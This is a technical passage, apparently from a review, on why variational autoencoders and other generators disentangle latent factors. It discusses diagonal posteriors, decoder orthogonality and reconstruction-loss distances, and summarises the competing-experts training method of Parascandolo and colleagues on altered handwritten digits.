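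The paper concludes that the flow removes the preference for orthogonality and leaves the pressure towards independent factors unchanged. But the flow also weakens a preference for smoother decoders, which arises because a diagonal Gaussian fits badly wherever the decoder bends sharply within the range of the posterior. The flow adds parameters and may be harder to train. If the disentanglement scores are based on the posterior mean, as is common, they may also drop because the mean is a poor summary of a curved distribution. The paper reports the scores for both kinds of model but not how orthogonal their decoders were, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the loss of orthogonality.

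A smaller change is to allow correlations in a Gaussian posterior, which Allen tested on dSprites with five runs per setting. Disentanglement and the orthogonality of the decoder's columns both broadly increased with β when posteriors were diagonal, but showed no clear trend with full covariance matrices. This makes curved posteriors or a complicated flow a less likely explanation for the result. A further test would keep the flow and add an explicit penalty on the orthogonality contrast. If the scores recovered, orthogonality would be the most likely cause.

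*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) offers a different explanation, attributing disentanglement to the way the reconstruction loss measures distances between images. These distances happen to correlate with the factors that the designers of the data sets chose. The two explanations overlap, since the same loss determines which influences count as perpendicular. For example, if a long bar slopes upwards at 45 degrees, moving it to the right and moving it up change almost the same pixels in opposite ways, so horizontal and vertical position have nearly parallel influences. For an upright square, the two influences are perpendicular. A diagonal posterior would therefore favour the usual coordinates for the square but not for the bar, even though the two data sets have the same factors.

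### Why the two findings are compatible

The drift changes how a generator's transformation is divided between its layers, while the diagonal posterior affects the layers' combined transformation. In the example with four coordinates, the true and the drifted layers both multiply the coordinates by 1, 2, 2 and 4 in total. The Jacobian of the whole generator is therefore diagonal before and after the drift, and the orthogonality contrast stays at zero, while the generic ratio rises from 1 to 1.23.

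Conversely, rotating standard Gaussian factors before the first layer doesn't change the generic ratio, but it usually leaves the columns of the whole generator no longer perpendicular. Each kind of independence can therefore fail without affecting the other.

The face generator was a variational autoencoder, so both tendencies could have acted on it at once. Even if separate latent variables controlled hair and head position, its hidden layers might not correspond to steps in the formation of a face. And if stretching a layer distorted the faces, the latent variables might still be disentangled.

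Which tendency matters also depends on the type of model. Normalising flows and generative adversarial networks lack the diagonal posterior that favours orthogonal influences in variational autoencoders. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* points out that flows are under the same pressure towards independent factors as variational autoencoders but usually don't disentangle them. Allen makes a similar observation about adversarial networks, where researchers have had to add penalties on the generator's derivatives.

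The experiments on both sides used small networks and simple images or cropped faces, so either effect may be weaker or stronger in a large generator. The study of drift also predates current image generators. Many of these contain a variational autoencoder that compresses images for a diffusion model, which learns to produce data by removing noise step by step. Allen leaves other kinds of training to future work. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, from 2026, still describes enforcing orthogonality efficiently in high dimensions as an open problem.

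### Training experts to compete

Another option is to build the separation into the training procedure. Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, did this with handwritten digits, each altered in one of ten ways. Eight of the changes moved the digit by four pixels in different directions, one inverted the contrast, and one added noise. The networks received no labels showing which change had been applied to which digit.

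Ten networks, called experts, each try to restore every changed digit. A discriminator, which learns to tell the experts' outputs from ordinary digits, scores each output, and only the highest-scoring expert learns from that example. An expert that is slightly better at removing noise therefore scores highest on more noisy digits, learns from them, and improves further. Learning to remove noise doesn't help much with moving a digit to the left, so the experts specialise. Similar changes are harder to separate. In one run, a single expert handled both left and lower-left shifts until about the 750th iteration, when another expert took over one of them.

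In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to reverse exactly one change. In the other three, one expert learned to reverse two changes and another learned none. A standard classifier recognised 40 per cent of the changed digits, but after the experts had restored them, its accuracy came close to the 99 per cent it achieved on the originals. The experts also worked on letters from other alphabets, and Parascandolo and colleagues could undo three changes to the same image by applying three experts in a row. This is good evidence that the experts learned reusable operations rather than just memorising digits.

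However, the method depends on how training starts and on the number of experts. Parascandolo and colleagues first trained all the experts to return their input unchanged. When they started from random weights, only one of ten runs went reasonably well, because an expert that won many kinds of examples early on tended to keep winning them. With 16 experts, six won no examples and could be removed, but with six experts the classifier's accuracy never exceeded 72 per cent.

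The setting is also easier than that of a general latent-variable model, because each digit has undergone only one change, whereas lighting and position act together in a photograph. And the experts need a separate sample of ordinary digits as a reference, which supplies information that the changed digits alone do not contain. Given only a mixture of white digits on black and black digits on white, for example, nobody could tell which kind had been inverted. The sample can be small, since 64 digits were enough to reach 96 per cent accuracy, and it doesn't have to contain the originals of the changed digits.
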